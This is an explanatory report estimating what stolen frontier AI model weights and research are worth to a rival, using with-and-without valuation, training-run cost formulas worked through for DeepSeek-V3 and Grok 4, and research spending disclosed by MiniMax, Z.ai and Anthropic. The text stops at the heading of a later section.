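# Estimating what stolen AI models and research are worth to a rival

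## What does a thief gain from stolen AI assets, and how is it measured?

The theft value of an AI asset is the difference between what a thief can do with the asset and what it could have done without it. This mainly concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build the most capable AI systems at a given time. Their assets are largely files and know-how. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inventory taken afterwards can't show the size of the theft. An estimate has to be based on what the thief would have spent, or how long it would have waited, if the theft had failed.

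### The assets

An AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The weights are set during training. In the long first stage, pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error slightly smaller, repeating this through trillions of words. In the second stage, post-training, the developer refines the model using human feedback and tasks with checkable answers. The final training run is the computation that produces a released model, including both stages but excluding earlier experiments. After training, anyone with the weights and suitable chips can run the model, which is called inference.

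Both activities use computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. The European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose a developer trains a model with ten times that amount, 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and rent for $2 an hour. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Inference takes far less computation per use. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) it handles, so a model with a trillion weights needs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for a thousand-token answer, one fifty-billionth of the training run.

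This imbalance is why model weights attract so much attention. The American research organisation RAND wrote in 2024 that weights result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing. Anyone who copies them gets the product of all three.

Developers use the other assets to build and run models. Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), they range from model architectures to tricks for running a finished model cheaply. Code is the software for training, experiments and inference. Training data includes raw text and images, which a rival can often collect for itself, and cleaned, labelled or specially written examples, which may have taken a great deal of skilled labour to produce.

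Stolen assets can overlap. A training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it, and a thief who takes all three still has only one recipe. Weights also contain some information about how they were produced. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that they reveal little beyond the model's architecture, unless the developer trained the model on its own internal papers, in which case the thief could query the model for what those papers contain.

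### With the asset and without it

Written out, the definition is a subtraction:

*theft value = thief's outcome with the asset − thief's outcome without it*

Accountants use a similar method to value a patent or a customer list. In the "with and without" method described by the valuation firm Marshall & Stevens (2025), the valuer forecasts a business's cash flows with the asset and without it, discounts both to present value and compares them. For stolen AI assets, the forecasts are of the thief's cash flows.

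Valuers also use a shortcut called replacement cost, which is the cost of creating an equivalent asset today, adjusted for obsolescence. Much writing on stolen models uses this method. It works well if the thief would otherwise have built the model. If the model was worth less to the thief than it would have cost to build, replacement cost overstates the gain. If the thief could not have built the model at any price, there is no replacement cost to measure, and the gain may be more than the owner spent.

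The value of a theft is the difference between how far a rival gets with the stolen assets and how far it would have got without them. The second quantity is harder to estimate, and it is easy to make the mistake of setting it to zero. In testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, the policy researcher Toner (2026) called Chinese AI scientists and engineers genuinely innovative, and warned against making policy as though Chinese advances rested solely on theft. A rival that innovates would have made some progress on its own.

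The gain from stealing the same file therefore depends on the thief. For example, three thieves who each copied the weights of the 10²⁶-FLOP model discussed earlier could gain different amounts.

One possible thief is a leading laboratory with 100,000 chips. Repeating the whole training run would take 29 days on those chips, but the laboratory more likely already has a model about as good, or will have one within weeks. The stolen file would therefore save it at most a month of computing time, and perhaps only show it a competitor's architecture.

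A state with 2,000 chips would gain a model it could hardly have built itself, since the same training run would take it about four years and the model would be obsolete by then. But it would still have to run the model on those 2,000 chips, which could produce at most about 35 million thousand-token answers a day, or 35,000 a day if every task takes a million tokens of reasoning. That would be very useful to an intelligence service but would do little for a national economy. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that where developers improve results by spending more computation on each answer, a thief must still pay the running costs, which at anything like the scale of leading models would be much higher than the training cost it avoided. The state also could not easily recoup that money by selling access. Banerjee expects the original developer to undercut it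 on price, because the developer has more chips and better economies of scale.

A criminal group with a few rented servers would never have trained a frontier model, so stealing one does not save it $140 million. Without the theft, it would have used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, and the best of those are some months behind the frontier. Its gain is the additional fraud or intrusion it can carry out with the stolen model but not with the open-weight model, plus the resale price. Banerjee suggests that some states might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights but doubts that the price would last, since a buyer with a free model only a couple of months older has little reason to pay it.

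### Three measures that do not add up

Estimates of theft value come in three forms.

The most common measure is the computing and money a thief saves. Ord uses it when he values stolen weights at the avoided cost of training a model of that level, which falls every year as training gets cheaper. The relevant quantity is replacement compute, the computation that this particular rival would need to produce an equivalent asset itself at the time of the theft. What the owner spent is a starting point for estimating it but can be badly out of date.

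Another measure is time. A rival's lag is the time it needs, at its own pace, to reach the capability another developer has now. Months erased are the part of that lag that theft removes, minus the time needed to put the stolen asset to use. If a rival is eight months behind and spends two months getting a stolen model to run well on its own machines, the theft has erased six months. For a well-funded laboratory, or a government that thinks it is in a race, the time saved may matter much more than the money.

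The last kind of gain is an ability the thief had no realistic way to get within any period that mattered to it, as was the case for the state with 2,000 chips. A dollar figure means little here because the thief could never have spent the money to develop the ability itself. The estimate has to describe what the thief can now do, whether that is a kind of cyberattack or research. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its owner's AI research five times faster. A lagging country that stole the model and had the chips to run it could also speed up its own research. Banerjee considers such a model a far better target than one already on sale.

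Adding all three measures together can overstate the gain, because money and time are often the same saving in different units. Suppose a rival has 10,000 chips and the theft spares it 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that saves about $140 million. It also saves 289 days of running all the chips. If an analyst prices those days at the $480,000 a day the rival spends on the chips, they also come to about $140 million. Adding the two figures would give $280 million, which counts every chip-hour twice.

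A less obvious version of the error combines savings from two alternatives. Suppose the rival could have finished in a month by renting 100,000 chips at a premium, for $200 million, or in 289 days on its own chips, for $140 million. The theft saves it either $200 million and a month, or $140 million and 289 days. An estimate that takes its dollars from one source and its months from another can easily end up counting $200 million and 289 days.

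Having a model nine months sooner may bring in customers or speed up work on the next model, and the total should include that benefit as well as the chip-hours saved. Each benefit should be counted only once, and all of them should be measured against the same account of what the rival would otherwise have done. Abilities can also be double-counted. If a stolen model speeds up research, and the faster research then shortens the rival's lag, the ability and the months saved are the same gain and should be counted once.

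### The thief's gain and everyone else's loss

The subtraction so far covers only the thief, but discussions of model theft usually include harm to others too. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists damage to the developer's business, the loss of potentially years of national advantage, and abuse by adversaries who strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it. Only the loss of national advantage comes close to theft value. The other harms fall on the owner and the public, and can vary independently of what the thief gains.

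A government could steal a model and use it to draft tax rules in a country where the developer has no customers. The government may then have gained years of AI development, even though the developer has lost no sales and nobody has been harmed.

Suppose an activist who believes all software should be free posts the weights of a new commercial model online. The activist gains only satisfaction. The developer could lose a lot of money, because it must now compete with hosting companies that can offer the same model without having paid to train it. If the model is no more dangerous than those already free to download, the public may even benefit overall.

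A thief might sell a retired model for a few thousand dollars to someone who removes its safeguards and distributes it. The thief makes little money, and the developer had already stopped earning from the model. But if the model can help a novice make a pathogen, and no freely available model can, the harm to everyone else could be enormous.

These examples are deliberately simplified, and a real theft would probably involve some of each. They show why a developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of a rival's gain. The cost of training a frontier model, which *AI Security Priorities* puts at hundreds of millions of dollars, is also a poor measure because it reflects the owner's past spending. How many years of advantage a thief could erase depends on how far behind the thief is, and the owner's spending is little help in estimating that.

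### Who needs the number

Protection is expensive, so a developer can't give every asset the strongest kind. Guarding know-how against the most capable states could mean isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work and travel, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who leave each organisation to weigh these burdens against an insight's value and potential for misuse. Moving a research team into a sealed building might be justified for a technique that rivals would take three years to rediscover, but probably not for one they will rediscover next month. A company deciding this on commercial grounds will care most about its own losses, while a government deciding whether to help pay has more reason to ask what a rival state would gain.

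Published figures are scarce. An early attempt, *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), estimated what an attacker saves on data, engineers and computing by stealing the small models inside mobile apps. It put five engineers for a year at $725,000, and a year of storage and training on one 305-gigabyte database at $38,040. This is replacement cost, and it assumes that the thief would otherwise have hired the team at the salaries used. The study took those salaries from large AI companies and acknowledged that they might be too high for smaller ones. It also found 60 cases in which several apps shared one model licence. An app maker that could have bought its own licence saved the licence fee, which may have been far less than $725,000.

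The gap is wider for frontier models. In a July 2026 RAND report on protecting these assets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues decline to quantify the impact of particular thefts and point to forecasting studies that have tried. They cite one, Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario. In it, China stays about six months behind the leading American company until early 2027, when it steals the weights of that company's best model and narrows the lead. The six months is a forecaster's judgement of the lag before the theft. Calculating how many months the theft erased would also require an estimate of how quickly China could put the stolen model to work.

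## What did the final training run cost?

A thief's savings on computing are the easiest to price, because the cost of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran and the hourly price per chip. Developers of the largest models rarely publish these figures, but outsiders can estimate them.

### The formula

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, writing for the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, use this calculation:

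*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The division gives the number of chip-hours, and the last step turns them into dollars. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

FLOP here means the total computation in the run. If a developer publishes the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, this can be estimated as 6 × weights × tokens. Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, as in inference, and calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. For these, the formula counts only the weights each token uses.

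The peak is the fastest rate at which a chip can do arithmetic, according to the manufacturer's specifications. It is higher for numbers with fewer bits, which are less precise but faster to multiply. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu use 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and 1.513 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit numbers.

Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation, and Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining. They assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

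The earlier estimate of $140 million for a 10²⁶-FLOP run was based on chips sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40% of the H800's 16-bit peak. At the extremes of these ranges, the same run would cost between $120 million (35% utilisation at $1.50 an hour) and $560 million (15% at $3.00). Both inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once, so Denain and Wu draw 50,000 random combinations and report the spread of the results.

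### DeepSeek-V3 worked through

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published unusually complete figures for DeepSeek-V3, a model it released in December 2024. It used 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export rules, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage and assumes a rent of $2 an hour:

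| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours can be checked against the model's size and training data. V3 has 671 billion weights, of which each token uses 37 billion, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 23% utilisation, measured against the chips' 8-bit peak because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI got the same figure, which is unremarkable. If anything, it thought the run surprisingly expensive for a model of this design.

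The same check works in the other direction. Utilisation of 15% would give 4.0 million chip-hours and 35% would give 1.7 million, and DeepSeek's count falls between the two. But an analyst has to match the utilisation to the right peak. Applying 23% to the 16-bit peak would give about 4 million hours, 50% more than DeepSeek reported.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from general scaling formulas for language models that the run took 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours. This nearly matches the other estimate of the computing required, but the paper prices the run at $2.9 million, about half as much, mainly because it assumes cheaper chip-hours.

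Both checks rely on what DeepSeek disclosed. Anyone can count the weights, because DeepSeek put them online, but outsiders have to take its word for the number of tokens.

DeepSeek said that the $5.576 million covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The 5,000 hours of post-training look small partly because DeepSeek trained V3 on reasoning examples from one of its R1-series models.

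The press nevertheless reported "$6 million" as the cost of the model. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared this to treating one line of a product's bill of materials as its whole cost. Their chip research firm, SemiAnalysis, believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. It estimated the total cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them.

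The $1.6 billion isn't the cost of V3 either, because the training run used about 4% of those chips for less than two months. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two also used them for trading, research and serving customers.

### Renting chips or owning them

According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably did not pay the $2 an hour. An owner's cost is electricity plus the value the chips lose while in use.

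Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated training costs in two ways. In the rental method, they multiplied chip-hours by historical cloud prices, which already include power and networking. In the ownership method, they counted the depreciation of the hardware used in each run, added 23% for networking, and then added the cost of energy. The rental estimates were about twice as high on average. Their full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), treats rental prices as less representative of actual costs but useful as a simple check.

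As a made-up example, suppose a developer pays $30,000 for a chip and its share of a server, and networking raises the total to $36,900. If the chip runs continuously for four years and is then worthless, each hour costs $1.05. Epoch AI's assumptions imply that an H100 and its supporting equipment draw about 1.3 kilowatts during training, so electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour adds about 13 cents an hour. At $1.18 an hour, V3's training would cost $3.3 million instead of $5.6 million. A cloud company would charge more for the same chip because it also has to make a profit and cover the hours when nobody rents it.

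The owner's figure depends heavily on how long the chip stays useful. If better chips make the chip worthless after two years, the cost rises to $2.24 an hour, which is more than the rent. Electricity matters much less. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and only $0.9 billion a year to operate.

When estimating what a theft is worth, the right price for the training run is what the thief would otherwise have paid. A company that would have rented chips saves the rent, while one with idle chips of its own saves little more than the electricity.

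### Reinforcement learning

So far the formula has used one utilisation figure for the whole run. This works for V3, which spent almost all its hours on pretraining, but it can give a badly wrong estimate for models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. In this part of post-training, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

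Pretraining uses text that already exists, so the chips can process many tokens at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write its answers, one token at a time. *RLBoost* (2025) shows that this writing stage takes up most of each training step. Some answers are much longer than others, and chips that finish early may sit idle until the longest is done. *ReFlow* (2026) describes newer systems, which reduce the waiting by running writing and training at the same time, so that training continues on answers from a slightly older version of the model.

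Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, giving a range of 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix. On H800s at $2 an hour, 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining at 25% utilisation costs about $22 million. The same amount of reinforcement learning would cost $28 million to $112 million using the main-text range, and $56 million to $560 million using the appendix range.

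Published examples are much smaller. The Chinese developer MiniMax used 512 H800 chips for three weeks in the reinforcement-learning stage of MiniMax-M1. That is 258,048 chip-hours, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the cost as $530,000.

DeepSeek did not publish a figure for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, so Epoch AI estimated one. It multiplied the number of training steps by the number and length of the answers in each, and got about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for the main stage, a fifth of the compute for V3's pretraining. At the same utilisation as that pretraining, this would cost about $1 million. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers DeepSeek generated per step, and warned that this could make its estimate twice too high. At 5% utilisation, the cost would approach that of V3's pretraining. Epoch AI considered this unrealistic, although both of Denain and Wu's later ranges include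 it.

Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI said it used ten times as much computing on this stage for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. An outsider who applied a pretraining utilisation figure to all of Grok 4's computation would probably underestimate the model's training cost.

### The largest known runs

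The training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is the most expensive with a detailed public estimate. Epoch AI puts it at 246 million H100-hours and $490 million. It priced the run by rental and by depreciation and got the same median both ways, but this agreement doesn't test the estimate of chip-hours, which both calculations use. Epoch AI based that estimate on details of Grok 3 and on xAI's often vague public statements. At Epoch AI's range of rental prices, $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour, the run would cost between $470 million and $540 million, but it published no range for the hours.

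Comparing the chip-hours with the computation suggests that the uncertainty is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Spread over 246 million chip-hours, that is 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, or 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak, which would be very high for a run with so much reinforcement learning. xAI may have used 8-bit numbers, or one of the two estimates may be wrong. If the FLOP figure is right and the chips managed 35% of their 16-bit peak, the run took about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million at $2 an hour.

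For other leading models of 2025, Epoch AI published estimates of computation but mostly not of cost:

| Model | Estimated FLOP | Published range | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | None | High-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | None | Low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ | Low-precision |

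At $140 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the range for Claude Opus 4 corresponds to $70 million to $280 million. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI instead estimated FLOP from the dollar cost. Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and was not a 10²⁶-FLOP model, according to a note by Mollick that Willison (2025) quotes. Even with that information, Epoch AI's range spans almost a factor of ten.

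When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the computation used to train a model from its test scores. On models whose computation it already knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. It overestimated the computation for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, by a factor of 4.6, and will tend to overstate what other efficient developers spent.

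Epoch AI's 2025 list gives no training computation figure for several leading models, including OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro. Epoch did not apply the test-score method to reasoning models such as o1, because they also improve their scores by using more computation on each answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the number of weights, the amount of training data and the length of training for several of their largest models.

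Figures for 2026 are even scarcer. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its research still named Grok 4 as the largest known run. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record among Epoch AI's cost estimates, which in July 2026 was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The true maximum is very likely higher. Epoch AI finds that training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. On that trend, a run one year after Grok 4 would cost about $1.7 billion. This is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model, but Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a company like it could afford such a run.

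### What the thief saves

The owner spent more than the cost of the final run, since development also requires experiments, failed runs and staff. That cost equals what the thief saves only if the thief already knew how to do the run.

A rival with 2,048 H800s, DeepSeek's training code and data, and engineers who knew how to use them could have reproduced V3 in 57 days. Having the weights would have saved it that computing time, worth $5.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The weights would have saved more for a rival whose less efficient software reached only 15% utilisation, because pretraining alone would have taken 82 days and cost $8 million. A rival that had the chips but did not know which design and settings would work would have had to pay for its own experiments as well as the training run, or settle for a worse model.

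## How much other development spending does the thief avoid?

A developer usually spends much more on working out what to train than on the final training run. It tries ideas on small models, generates artificial training text, abandons runs that go wrong and trains models it never releases. A thief who copies the weights avoids all of these development costs, including staff salaries, so the cost of the final run may be far too low an estimate of what the thief saves.

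### The final run's share of research computing

Developers rarely publish what they spend on research computing. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, did so when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Most of their models are public, so Denain and Wu could estimate the cost of each final training run from its chip-hours, add up the runs and compare the total with each company's disclosed spending.

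A company pays for the research behind a model months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu assumed a one-quarter delay between spending and release. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with the models it released from October 2024 to September 2025.

In each of the simulation's 50,000 random draws, the researchers applied one utilisation figure and one chip price to every model, because they thought these mostly reflect market conditions at the time. Separate draws for each model would have let high and low errors cancel out, making the total look more certain than it is. If a company had published too little to calculate a model's FLOP, the researchers drew the FLOP figure from a range too.

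For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate of its 2024 spending, which covers the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Company | Research computing in a year | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
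| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final runs accounted for a minority of research computing spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $10.40 in total, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40.

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million (90% range $5 million to $51 million). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% range 6.4% to 23.5%), about the same as Z.ai's. The 12.2% is a lower bound because the calculation removes the cost of Hailuo's final runs but leaves the research behind them in the total.

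A separate breakdown by Epoch AI puts MiniMax's spending on research computing at $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025. The $141 million figure covers those three quarters plus the last quarter of 2024, so both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in that earlier quarter. If the breakdown is right, MiniMax's true share was below 22.6%.

Z.ai's disclosed figure covers fees paid to outside computing companies but not hardware it owned, so its true share may also be a little lower. Denain and Wu left out models that the companies sold to customers without releasing them publicly. Including these would make the shares higher, but they doubt that this matters much.

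The shares are also shares of money, and the shares of computation would differ. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because the chips sit idle between jobs and while engineers fix errors. If final runs took 10% of the money and reached 30% utilisation, while everything else reached 15%, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP. An analyst who multiplied the final run's FLOP by ten to estimate replacement compute would get nearly double the right answer.

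### Staff

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, the mobile-app study, engineers' pay made up 94% of the thief's total saving of $772,040, while labelling 750,000 images added only $9,000. The study put the price of a licence to use a commercial model offline at $50,000 to $200,000 a year. Even at $200,000 a year, an app maker would have had to license a model for almost four years before building one became cheaper.

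Computing is a much larger part of the cost of frontier models. The 2024 cost study by Cottier and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, since the models whose costs it broke down date from 2020 (GPT-3) to 2023 (Gemini Ultra). It estimated that research staff made up 29% to 49% of development cost if their pay includes company shares, and 19% to 33% if it doesn't.

More recent figures come from the same listings that Denain and Wu used. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first three quarters of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research computing in the first half of the year. Staff cost 34% as much as research computing at MiniMax and 39% as much at Z.ai. The staff figures cover all employees, including any who didn't work on building models, so the research staff probably cost less.

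A rival with fewer good researchers may need more computing to get the same results. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. Under that equation, a company with half the research labour needs about 2.3 times the computing to progress at the same rate. The exponents are assumptions, and Tadepalli presents the equation as only one possible form. But the calculation shows why the owner's spending on experiments can be a poor guide to what a less skilled rival would need to spend.

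### Anthropic's prospectus

In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares, and in November it added its third-quarter results. The spending it reported is far larger than MiniMax's or Z.ai's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025. Spending came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

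These totals combine research with serving customers, and a thief avoids only some of the research. R&D World charts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion. Adding this to the $8.945 billion for computing would be wrong, because the sum of $18.7 billion exceeds Anthropic's operating expenses of about $17.0 billion (revenue of $16.286 billion plus an operating loss of $693 million). If both figures come from the same accounts, at least $1.7 billion of computing is also counted under research and development, and research computing in the half-year was between $1.7 billion and $8.9 billion.

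The 2025 split between research and serving doesn't narrow this down. Epoch AI used press reports from before the prospectus to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers. By that estimate, serving took 60 cents of each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have cost $10.2 billion to serve, which is more than Anthropic's whole computing bill. Serving must have taken a smaller share of revenue by then, but these figures don't show how much smaller.

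Some of Anthropic's spending would not have been a cost for a rival. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.5 billion in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the third-quarter figure includes $2.0 billion of accounting charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion for computing under short-term contracts, which cost Anthropic significantly more than its multi-year ones. The theft would save less for a rival with cheaper long-term contracts.

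Rijo also reports about $895.4 billion in commitments to future spending, mostly on computing. Almost none of this is part of the cost of an existing model.

### Which model do the experiments belong to?

Even with perfect accounts, it would be hard to work out how much a single model cost to develop. An experiment that finds a better way to adjust the weights can improve every model the developer trains afterwards, and no accounting rule can determine how much of the experiment's cost belongs to each model.

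Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on research computing in a year and releases three models, whose final runs cost $300 million, $150 million and $50 million. Charging the whole $5 billion to the largest model overstates its cost, because the other two used the same research. An analyst who did this for each model would count $15 billion of research computing when the developer spent only $5 billion. Charging the largest model only for its $300 million run understates its cost, because without the experiments nobody would have known how to do that run.

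A common compromise is to divide the cost of research among the models in proportion to the cost of their final runs. Final runs here are 10% of total spending, so each model's total cost is ten times the cost of its run. The largest model's run cost $300 million, which puts its total at $3 billion. The three totals now add up to $5 billion, but the division is still arbitrary. The smallest model might have been the hardest to get right and used a third of the experiments. It might also have been trained on the largest model's outputs, in which case it could not have existed without the largest model's run.

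Some of this year's research spending is on experiments for next year's models, while this year's models depend on discoveries paid for in earlier years. These amounts roughly cancel out if a company spends about the same every year, but not if it is growing fast, because most of its spending is recent and much of it is for larger models still to come.

The one-quarter delay in Denain and Wu's method has a large effect on the estimate. If a company's research spending quadruples every year, moving the spending period back another quarter reduces the spending counted by 29%. A final-run share of 10% would become 14%, and the cost of a model with a $500 million run would fall from $5 billion to about $3.5 billion. One quarter is a reasonable guess, but research can easily take longer than that to reach a released model.

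### What stolen weights replace

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief the cost of an experiment only if the experiment contributed to that model and the thief would otherwise have had to repeat it. The final training run usually meets both conditions if the thief would have trained a similar model. So do the experiments used to choose the model's size, data mixture and training schedule, unless the thief already knew what to choose. The thief also avoids the cost of generating synthetic text for the run, but gets only the text's effect on the weights and would have to generate or steal the text itself to train another model on it.

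Much of the remaining research does not help a thief who has only the weights. The weights result from the design the developer chose and contain no record of the designs it rejected or why. The developer still has that knowledge and will use it to build the next model. A thief who also wants to build a new model may have to run many of the same experiments, in which case the theft has only postponed that spending.

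Anthropic treats this kind of knowledge as valuable. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers."

The owner might also have spent money on work the thief would never have paid for. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026. A rival indifferent to safety could skip most of this work, but probably not all of it, since some safety work also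 makes a model follow instructions more reliably. One week at one company is weak evidence, and a 6% correction is small next to the other uncertainties.

The largest correction may come from what a follower can learn legally. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that competitors can study how a finished model behaves to work out how its developer built it. Just knowing that something is possible can help, because a company can then stop spending money on the alternatives. The value of the theft doesn't include the cost of experiments that a follower would have skipped anyway because of this legal knowledge.

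If followers skip many experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of their research computing. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is barely above OpenAI's share, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax may also have gained more than ideas from its competitors. Anthropic says the company extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models, which would have given it training data as well.

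### A worked example

Suppose a rival steals the weights of a model whose final training run cost $500 million, about Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Assume that final runs make up 10% of the owner's spending on research computing, and that its spending on experiments is divided among its models in proportion to the cost of their final runs. The model's share of research computing is then $5 billion, of which $4.5 billion went to work outside the final run. Assume also that the rival would otherwise have built an equivalent model at the same prices and with the same efficiency.

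| Estimate | What the rival would otherwise have paid for | Calculation | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The final run | $500 million | $0.5 billion |
| Middle | The final run and a third of the other research | $500 million + ⅓ × $4.5 billion | $2.0 billion |
| High | The final run and all the other research | $500 million ÷ 0.10 | $5.0 billion |

The low figure applies to a rival that already had the methods and lacked only the finished model, such as a competing laboratory with a similar design. The high figure applies only to a rival that had learned nothing from publications, models anyone can download or its own earlier work. A company capable of a $500 million training run is unlikely to know so little, so $5 billion is better treated as an upper limit on the computing saved at this level of efficiency.

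Something like the middle figure is more realistic for most followers, but it relies on a guess about the fraction of experiments they must repeat. If that fraction is one third, the final run is 25% of the rival's research computing, which is close to MiniMax's 22.6%. Using MiniMax's share instead would give $2.2 billion, or $4.1 billion if the Hailuo video models are left out and the share falls to 12.2%. Leaving out those models nearly doubles the answer, so the middle figure should probably come with a range at least that wide.

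Including staff costs would raise the middle figure to about $2.7 billion if the rival's staff cost 34% to 39% as much as its research computing, as at MiniMax and Z.ai. But the rival would save those salaries only if it hired fewer people because of the theft. If it moved its researchers to another project instead, it would gain their time but still have to pay them.

The saving also depends on what the rival plans to do next. If it only wants to use the stolen model, it avoids the full $2.0 billion of computing. If it wants to train a successor and needs to learn what half of the $1.5 billion of experiments would teach it, it still has to spend $750 million on those experiments, so the theft saves it $1.25 billion.

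## How quickly does the saving shrink as computing and methods improve?

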